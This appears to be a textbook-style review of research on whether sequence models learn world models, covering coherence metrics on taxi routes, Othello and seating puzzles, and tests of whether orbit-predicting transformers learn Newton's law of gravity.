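The measures apply to worlds that behave like a deterministic finite automaton. An automaton of this kind has a finite number of states, a starting state, and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next token. Unlike a hidden Markov model, it involves no randomness. Only some tokens are legal in each state. The lamp is a simple example, since the report "on" is legal only if the lamp is on. Board games also qualify, though they have many more states.

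A network recovers the automaton if the continuations it can produce after any legal history are exactly the legal ones. In symbols, for every state *q* and every history *s* that leads to *q*,

*L*ₘ(*s*) = *L*_W(*q*)

Here *L*ₘ(*s*) is the set of continuations that the network *m* gives positive probability after *s*, and *L*_W(*q*) is the set of continuations legal from *q* in the world *W*.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if its next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every legal history the network gives a positive probability to every legal next token and to no illegal one. A continuation is legal if each of its tokens is legal when it comes up, and the network can produce it if each token has a positive probability at that point. So if the tokens the network can produce are always the legal ones, the continuations it can produce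 are also the legal ones.

### Nearly exact prediction without a board

The theorem does not justify judging a network by how often its next move is legal, as a variant of the game Connect-4 shows. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns and continue until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

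A predictor that ignores the moves and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 makes no mistakes until a column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, it has 1,001 possible heights and is full at only one of them. The share of states with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent. In all of these states the predictor's choices are legal, although it has no information about the board.

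To predict exactly, it would also have to be right about the remaining 0.7 per cent of states, the only ones in which the board affects the next move.

### Continuations that tell two states apart

A better test uses longer continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Distinguishing states this way resembles Shalizi and Crutchfield's grouping of histories by their futures, but it depends only on which futures are possible, not on how probable they are.

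Telling two states apart may take a long continuation. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two Connect-4 boards that allow the same next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal from only one of them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both. The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from one state and become illegal from the other only at the last move.

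A tiny version of the game is enough to show the three measures. It has two columns, L and R, with room for two discs each.

- **Compression precision** compares histories that lead to the same state. LR and RL both leave one disc in each column. If a network accepts another L after LR but not after RL, it has made a compression error, and the pair scores 0. If it accepts the same continuations after both, the pair scores 1.
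- **Distinction recall** is the share of the true boundary that the network detects. After LR each column has one disc, but after LL the left column is full. Two continuations in the boundary are legal only after LR: L, and R followed by L. Suppose that a network correctly rejects L straight after LL, but accepts R followed by L. It has found one difference out of two, so its recall is 1/2.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real. If a network rejects both L and R after LL, it treats R as a difference between the two histories, although R is legal after both. Only one of its two differences is real, so its precision is 1/2.

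The predictor that ignores the board gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0.

Applying these definitions to a real network requires some approximations. Networks never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so Vafa and colleagues count a token as accepted if its probability is above 0.01. There are also too many continuations to check them all, so for compression they sample 30 complete continuations that the network accepts after one history and check whether it accepts them after the other. If it rejects any of them, the pair scores 0.

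### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

The data came from pickup and drop-off points that New York City had released for taxi rides in early 2014. Vafa and colleagues matched these points to a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street is one direction of travel between two neighbouring intersections. They wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N, SW and E, followed by an end-of-ride token. A state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

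The records did not include the routes that the taxis took, so the researchers generated three kinds:

- Shortest paths follow the shortest route between the two points. There were 2.9 million of these.
- Noisy shortest paths follow the shortest route after random delays have lengthened some streets, as traffic would. The researchers used 50 different sets of delays and obtained 31 million routes.
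- Random walks start anywhere and take up to 100 random turns, and the place where the walk stops becomes the destination. There were 91 million of these.

They trained transformers from scratch on each kind. For trips between new pairs of points, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The table gives its other scores and those of the other two networks, as fractions of 1.

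| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The position probe is linear and predicts the current intersection from the last layer. It scored 0.10 on an untrained network.

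The three networks look almost equally good on the older tests, but the coherence measures separate them. The random-walk network nearly always distinguished different states, but it failed on half of the pairs that it should have treated alike. A test that compared only the next turn would have missed this failure, because the network's compression score was 100 per cent by that standard.

### Drawing the implied map

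Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's directions. They sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm to trace them on a map that had the intersections in their real places but no streets. The algorithm drew a real street wherever one fitted the next turn. Where no real street fitted, it added a false one to whichever nearby intersection let the route continue longest. In the main version, false streets could be up to half a mile long, and each intersection could have at most four exits, all in different directions.

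The resulting maps look little like Manhattan. The map for the random-walk network has streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the blocks in between. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map.

The researchers tested whether a few errors in the routes could explain the incoherent map. About 20 per cent of the random-walk network's routes were invalid on these trips, which were longer than most in training. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed one turn at random in 20 per cent of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network does not simply have the right map and make a few mistakes when writing out routes.

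The control rules out isolated, random errors, but not the possibility that the network has an accurate map and sometimes tracks its position on it incorrectly. Such a network would give a series of turns that would be correct in another part of the city, and the algorithm would have to add nonexistent streets to fit them.

### Detours

A driver with a good map can find a way around a closed road. To test whether the networks could do the same, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the turn a network produced with a random legal one, making sure the destination could still be reached within 100 moves. The table shows the fraction of routes that were still valid.

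| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In a harder version of the test, each detour used the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. The random-walk network still completed 51 per cent of its routes when 75 per cent of turns were detours of this kind. MIT's news article on the research, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, reported that detours made all the navigation models fail. This overstates the problem for the random-walk network, which completed 97 per cent of its routes when half of its turns were random.

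The shortest-path network handled detours even worse than the table suggests. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of routes would have no detour. In the harsher version, 66 per cent of its routes were valid, with a standard error of five points. Even a single detour seems to have made a route invalid nearly every time.

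### Othello again

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27.

They simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that at least two of the games had reached, which gave them pairs of histories for the compression test. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the first few moves. But the test follows continuations to the end of the game, and the network trained on random games passed nearly every time. This is strong evidence that it treats identical boards alike, whatever mixture of rules it uses to compute the board.

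The researchers also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of the championship network's games that remained legal fell from 100 to 66 per cent. When the chance was 10 per cent, the share fell to 5 per cent. The random-game network's share stayed at 96 per cent or higher at every replacement rate up to 50 per cent, even when the replacement was the legal move it ranked lowest.

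### Seating puzzles

The last test used language models trained on ordinary text. Three people sit in three seats, and the model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3", so a model should judge any further statement, such as "B is next to C", the same way after either pair.

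Vafa and colleagues could not see the models' token probabilities, so they asked the models directly whether a further statement was possible and let them reason in writing before answering. The table's first column of figures shows the share of puzzles each model solved when the statements fixed the whole arrangement.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
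| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

They write that no model had a compression score above 0.40, but their own table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) 0.53.

GPT-4's low score looks worse than it is because the scoring was strict. Each pair of histories came with five further statements, and a model failed the pair if it judged any one of them inconsistently. If the judgements were independent, a model that was consistent on 73 per cent of statements would pass about 21 per cent of pairs, which is GPT-4's score. A model that guessed yes or no at random would pass 3 per cent. GPT-4 therefore did better than guessing, but it was far from reliable on a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

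These models all date from 2024 or earlier. The test also provides little evidence about their activations, because the models could write out their reasoning, and an inconsistent answer might come from a mistake in that written reasoning.

### The choice of threshold

The compression test is very strict for the taxi networks too. Thirty continuations of 50 turns would give 1,500 chances for a network to accept a turn after one route and reject it after the other. If this happened on just one turn in 1,000, independently each time, the network would pass only about 22 per cent of pairs. The difference can also be trivial, because a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other counts as accepted and then rejected.

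Vafa and colleagues therefore tried other thresholds. These are the results for the random-walk network, from a smaller sample than the one in the main table:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A very low threshold accepts almost any turn, so all states begin to look alike. The researchers conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. That is right for the two networks trained on shortest paths, whose distinction scores are always low. It seems too strong for the random-walk network, which at a threshold of 0.0001 scores well on distinction and passes about four fifths of the compression pairs.

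A more basic problem is that the measures can penalise a network for accurately predicting purposeful behaviour. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, because shortest routes never include one. The measures count this as rejecting a legal turn. Good prediction leads to recovery of the map only if the training data can contain every legal continuation, and shortest routes leave most of them out. The shortest-path network's low distinction recall may therefore partly reflect how accurately it learned its data.

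A compression error can result from good prediction. In the noisy data, the route so far is evidence about which streets are slow, so two routes to the same corner may justify different expectations about the rest of the ride. The order of moves in a championship game might also be evidence about the players, as it was evidence of their skill in Karvonen's chess network.

This can't explain the results of the detour test, however. No training route contains a turn onto a street that does not exist, so a network that makes one after a detour has made a real error. If the network had a map and planned its route from the current corner, the detour should have done little harm, even though the test takes the networks outside their training data. A shortest-path network never sees a route with a wrong turn, and any network may behave oddly on unfamiliar input, but a map is useful largely because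 it still works after a wrong turn.

### An accurate map and a lost position

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas used the random-walk network's activations to give a different account of it in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time by finding the vector closest to the current activations.

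The network also uses these vectors. The researchers took rides that were one move from the destination, subtracted the vector for the current intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that led from the new intersection to the destination. It never chose that move without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time with the vectors of random intersections.

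To test whether the model represents streets, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict which intersection a move in that direction would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal moves at intersections left out of their training. This result is weaker than the one for positions, though some of the errors may come from the probes rather than the model.

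Beckmann and colleagues found a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which they call a goal compass. After they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

They attribute the network's errors to overlap between its intersection vectors, because it packs more than 4,500 of them into a space where about 240 dimensions hold most of the variation. Usually the vector for the true position is by far the most active. When it weakens, random activity can make the vector for a wrong intersection more active, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but impossible at the real one. This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. The network also carries over its position from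 several earlier moves, which helps it recover.

The position signal weakens most when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such moments make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary random-walk data. In trips like those used to draw the maps, they make up 5.4 per cent and account for 57 per cent of the impossible turns. Repeated detours cause the same problem by keeping the taxi away from its destination.

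The compression scores have a similar cause, according to Beckmann and colleagues. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. From the activations, they could correctly identify the intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. They then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 when the destination was up to four moves away, and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. The drop can't be due only to longer rides offering more chances to disagree. Between destinations 31 to 45 moves away and those more than 60 away, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.17 and the rate of impossible turns rose almost eightfold, while the typical continuation grew only from 83 to 85 moves.

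This is good evidence that the drawn map misrepresents what the random-walk network learned, but it does not show that the network fully recovered the automaton. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, about a third of the way to a perfect score, so something else must account for the rest of the gap. Vafa and colleagues also define recovery by which continuations a network accepts, so a network that fails to track its position on long rides does not meet their definition, however good its map is.

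The two networks trained on shortest paths also did badly in this study. The averaged vectors reliably identified the position at only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections. A linear probe did much better on the shortest-path network, reaching 92 per cent accuracy, close to the original figure of 0.91. But when the researchers edited the position along the probe's directions, the edit had little effect on the next turn. The network made the intended move only 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent without an edit.

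Both networks estimated the direction to the destination fairly accurately. A rough estimate of direction can't produce exact shortest routes 97 per cent of the time, so the shortest-path network must also have learned something more specific about those routes. It is unclear what that is.

### Why random data helped

In the MIT article, Vafa says random data has an advantage because random players make all the possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a network recovers the structure of a world to the extent that its data require it to, and that sensible taxi routes and expert games cover only a small part of what is possible.

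The random datasets were also much larger, which confounds the comparisons. They had 31 times as many random walks as shortest paths, and well over 100 times as many random Othello games as championship games. The noisy shortest paths provide a partial control. The network trained on them was the same size as the random-walk network and saw more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its data five times. It still scored only 0.05 for compression. So the amount of training does not explain the difference, although the number of distinct routes might explain some of it.

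The failures that Beckmann and colleagues traced also fit the coverage explanation, since they cluster in situations that even random walks rarely produce. But random data may help only when there is a lot of it. When Balogh and Jelasity trained networks on 500,000 chess games each, the one trained on random games failed more often against random moves than the one trained on high-quality games.

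### Longer training and other objectives

The random-walk network had gone through its data only once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained smaller networks on the same routes for six passes, because performance was still improving after one. When random detours replaced 75 per cent of turns, ordinary next-token prediction produced valid routes 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in the original study. The compression score was 0.65.

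Teoh and colleagues also tried an additional training objective. At each step, a small second network takes the main network's final activations and the next token, and predicts the final activations at the following step. This rewards the main network for keeping a complete summary of the ride in one place, which a transformer does not otherwise need. They prove that perfect success at both objectives would make the final activations a belief state. In practice, the score with detours rose to 95 per cent and compression rose to 0.71. The drawn map also had fewer false streets, most of them short.

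The gain in compression is uncertain. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the same two networks, the scores were 0.52 with ordinary training and 0.56 with the extra objective. The large network from 2024 also scored 0.52, so by this measure the longer training made no difference. The smaller networks did lose their position less often than the large one on long trips, about a third as often with ordinary training and a sixth as often with the extra objective.

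Other training objectives may help when the data is less varied. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several future tokens at once improved its compression score on the shortest-path routes and made it more robust to detours at 1 per cent of turns.

Researchers have also adapted the approach to language models. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) compares the sets of legal continuations after different sequences of chess moves. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests models more directly by giving them the initial state of a small artificial world and a list of events, then asking for the complete final state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95 per cent of the time after one event and 13 per cent of the time after 64. Its errors built up more slowly than they would have with an independent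 5 per cent risk of error at each event, which would have left it right only about 4 per cent of the time after 64. All six models sometimes gave the correct state for a longer list of events despite getting a shorter version of the same list wrong.

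## Planetary orbits: whether predicting positions teaches the law of gravity

The taxi networks only had to predict the next turn. Transferring to a different task is a harder test. Astronomy has a famous example of two theories that predict equally well but differ greatly in how well they transfer.

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and its present place on it can predict its future positions very accurately. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and the planet:

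*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The force keeps changing the planet's velocity, and the resulting path is Kepler's ellipse. Kepler's and Newton's theories make nearly the same predictions for planets. But MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that Newton's law also applies to the flight of a cannonball, the tides and the launch of a satellite.

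Kepler's description fully specifies a planet's state. If we know the star's mass, we can calculate the planet's ellipse, place on the ellipse and direction of travel from its position and velocity, and vice versa. Kepler's and Newton's theories differ in their rules for how that state changes. A network could therefore track the state of an orbit perfectly without representing any forces.

### The inductive bias probe

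Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had got as far as Newton. Their test relies on the fact that any learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest. The kind of pattern it tends to guess is its inductive bias. A physicist with a few measurements of a force will guess that it depends on masses and distances, and not on the day of the week. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should also make guesses that depend on the state. They test this with fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task:

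1. They choose a new quantity that depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of histories with their labels.
3. They record the copy's guesses for other histories.
4. They repeat this with many random quantities and fresh copies, and compare the guesses.

When the states are distinct, like boards, the test gives two scores. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the chance that two histories leading to the same state receive the same guess. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the chance that two histories leading to different states receive different guesses. In symbols,

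R-IB = P(*m*_D(*x*) = *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = P(*m*_D(*x*) ≠ *m*_D(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′))

where φ(*x*) is the state after history *x*, and *m*_D(*x*) is the guess of the copy fine-tuned on dataset *D*.

As a small example, suppose the lamp starts switched off and each dataset labels just two histories, PP, which leaves it off, and PW, which leaves it on. Suppose also that the network guesses from the last action alone, so it gives every history ending in W the same label as PW. The table shows its guesses for three longer histories.

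| Labels for off and on | WPP (off) | WWW (off) | PWW (on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

WPP and WWW both leave the lamp off, but the network's guesses for them agree in only two of the four rows, so R-IB is 0.5. A network that tracked the lamp would score 1. For D-IB, the guesses for WPP and PWW differ in two rows, and those for WWW and PWW differ in none. Two of the eight comparisons therefore differ, so D-IB is 0.25. A network that tracked the lamp would score 0.5, because half of the rows give both states the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

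### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The orbit data came from simulated systems of one star and up to ten planets. The simulations left out the planets' weak pull on one another. Each record listed the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each bin was about two million kilometres wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million records, or 20 billion tokens.

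The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. Repeating a planet's last position would already give more than 0.99, but the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of this simple rule when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

The state of an orbit is a list of numbers, so the probe measured how far apart the guesses were instead of whether they matched. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

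Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each of the eight planets of our solar system, giving it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. They rescaled the forces so that the strongest force on each planet had length 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The network then only had to predict arrows that point from each planet towards the Sun and grow longer as the planet comes closer, but it predicted them poorly.

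They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned a different formula each time, and none resembled Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples of predictions from an oracle, which averaged the forces for the two most similar states it had seen.

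The formulas show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas do not show that. According to their appendix, the samples were random draws from the predictions for a single test set, so it is more likely that no short formula fitted the predictions and the search returned a different bad one each time.

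The comparison with the oracle is also a little unfair. The oracle received each planet's mass, but the network could not work it out from the positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the orbits. This network did no better, and the search produced *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ.

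### A line of positions and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on two simpler worlds. In one, an object moves along a line of two to five positions, and each token records a step left, a step right or no move. The other was Othello. On each world they trained a transformer, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). All but the transformer carry a running summary from token to token. The networks' most probable move was always legal on the five-position line and at least 99.2 per cent of the time in Othello.

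On the line, the probe scores were high with two or three positions and fell as the number of positions grew. The table gives the scores for five positions and for Othello.

| Architecture | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
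| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

They write that every network did worse on Othello than on the line. This is true of D-IB, but four of the five networks had a higher R-IB on Othello.

The Othello scores are hard to interpret. A transformer with random weights, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello games apparently left R-IB unchanged and made D-IB worse. But Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. The transformer trained on games answered that question correctly 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that started from random weights. Training on games improved accuracy for all five architectures on all three questions. The networks had evidently learned something about the board that carried over to new tasks but that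 the probe did not detect.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores also did better on these questions. They report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. Networks with better combined scores tended to do worse, though much of this is due to one outlier, the untrained RNN.

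The random labels may be one reason for the mismatch. Two boards that differ by one disc are different states, so the test gives them unrelated labels. Even a network with an excellent representation of the board would tend to make the same guess for two nearly identical boards, which lowers its D-IB. The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. When the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

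### Boards with the same legal moves

The probe was more informative about which states the networks confuse. Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, just as the three middle positions on a line of five all allow a step either way. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by their legal next moves, so they split D-IB by whether the two states in a pair had the same ones. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The difference was in the same direction for every architecture in both worlds. However, boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, and the comparison does not control for that.

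A second experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board, does not have this problem. Even when a network got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched the real ones exactly. Its errors tended to fall on discs that did not affect which moves were legal next.

This seems to conflict with the linear probes that classify more than 99 per cent of Othello squares correctly, and with the principle that a perfect predictor must distinguish any two boards that allow different future moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) helps to reconcile these results. Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello transformer and grouped the squares in each position by whether they affect the legal next moves. Linear probes were less accurate on the squares that don't affect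 them at every layer, and the gap grew in later layers, but accuracy on those squares was still better than chance.

Rofin and colleagues then traced where the training signal for each group came from. They distinguish three routes by which a prediction error can shape the representation at a given move:

- The direct route is the error on the very next move.
- In pre-caching, the error comes from a later move, whose computation uses attention to look back at this one.
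- In circuit sharing, the error improves weights that the network uses at every move, so a skill that it needs elsewhere also appears here.

For squares that do not affect the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two contributions were positive, so the network learns these squares too, with a weaker signal. The grouping that Beckmann and colleagues found among the taxi network's intersection vectors is similar.

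### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

None of this explains why the orbit network failed to predict forces, since the direction of the force depends only on where the planet is relative to its star. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the tokens kept the network from forming a good map of space.

Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with a random vector, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data, including that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues used the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, and tried to recover each bin's coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in its input vector. The R² was about 0.86. For bins spread evenly over 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit with the recovered coordinates,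 it broke up into four blurred clouds.

But the same network predicted positions very precisely, so it must have had more exact information about the bins. That information could be encoded nonlinearly, or later layers could compute it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, and they probed only this network's input vectors, which leaves the second open. Their result shows that distances were not easy to read from the input, which would make forces hard to learn from a few examples.

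They used a simpler problem, predicting points on a sine wave, to see what produces a good map. Over the range they tested, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33)

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. Fewer bins therefore give a better map, at the price of coarser positions.

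The alternative is to drop the bins and have the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up as the network fed its predictions back into itself, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

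### Ellipses with a long context, forces with a short one

A good internal map of space was not enough for a network to learn Newtonian gravity. Liu and colleagues trained networks on elliptical orbits around a fixed star and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The Keplerian set consisted of the ellipse's longest and shortest radii and a vector giving its orientation and elongation. The Newtonian set consisted of the strength of the force and its two components. The table shows approximate R² values from the best layer for each quantity.

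| Positions the network can see | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

They chose a context of two because Newton's law needs no more than that. For a short time step Δ*t*,

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

where *r* is now the planet's position as a vector and *a* is its acceleration, the force divided by its mass. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Without a force, it would carry on to (1.020, 0.199). In the units of this study the acceleration is (−1, 0), which shifts the planet by −0.040 in the first coordinate. The result is (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimal places.

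A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to the orbit, so it has to compute the effect of the force from the planet's position. With a longer context it can use either method. As the context grew, the networks became steadily more Keplerian, relying more on fitting an ellipse, and their predictions became more accurate. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two.

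The evidence for forces is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe can therefore recover the components of the force from activations that contain the last two positions and the predicted next one, even if the network never used a force to make the prediction. This does not explain how the probe recovered the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations to check whether the network uses the force.

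Their orbits were also easier in one important respect, because every star had the same mass. The stars in the original study ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and a heavier star bends a planet's path more. A network cannot work out the star's mass from two positions, so one restricted to two could not have predicted those orbits accurately.

### Is next-token prediction at fault?

The data could have been the problem. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which more data of the same kind would not help. In suitable units, a force that falls with the square of the distance and one that grows in proportion to distance both produce the same circular orbit at radius 1, so even a perfect recording of that orbit would not show which law produced it. Releasing an object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because its acceleration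 is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

This does not explain the orbit network's failure, because its training data included orbits of many sizes and shapes. The second law would put the star at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus, so the data contained enough to favour Newton's law.

Liu and colleagues show that a network trained to predict the next position can represent forces, but not that it will do so when it could fit ellipses instead. Their networks with a long context predicted better but represented forces less accurately, so the training objective favoured ellipses. The researchers got networks to represent forces by shortening the context, which removed information that the ellipse method needs. They also replaced the tokens with continuous numbers, so their successful networks were not strictly next-token predictors.

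Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept next-token prediction and the 7,000 bins but changed other parts of the training. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, an ordinary network's force directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.337 with the true ones. This rose to 0.544 when the network predicted positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own representation of each body would change. The directions were still far off, since a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees. These figures come from one training run per version. The version that learned force directions best did not predict positions best.

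The context of 1,000 observations and the poor map of space both seem to have contributed to the original failure. But training on next-token prediction didn't correct it, because the model could reach low loss without learning forces.

### What a failure after fine-tuning means

Vafa and colleagues deliberately treat a network as a learning procedure and ask what it learns when it is trained further on a little data. That is a sensible question for anyone who wants to use a trained network in science. It differs from asking what the network already represents, because fine-tuning changes the weights and may not use a representation that is already there.

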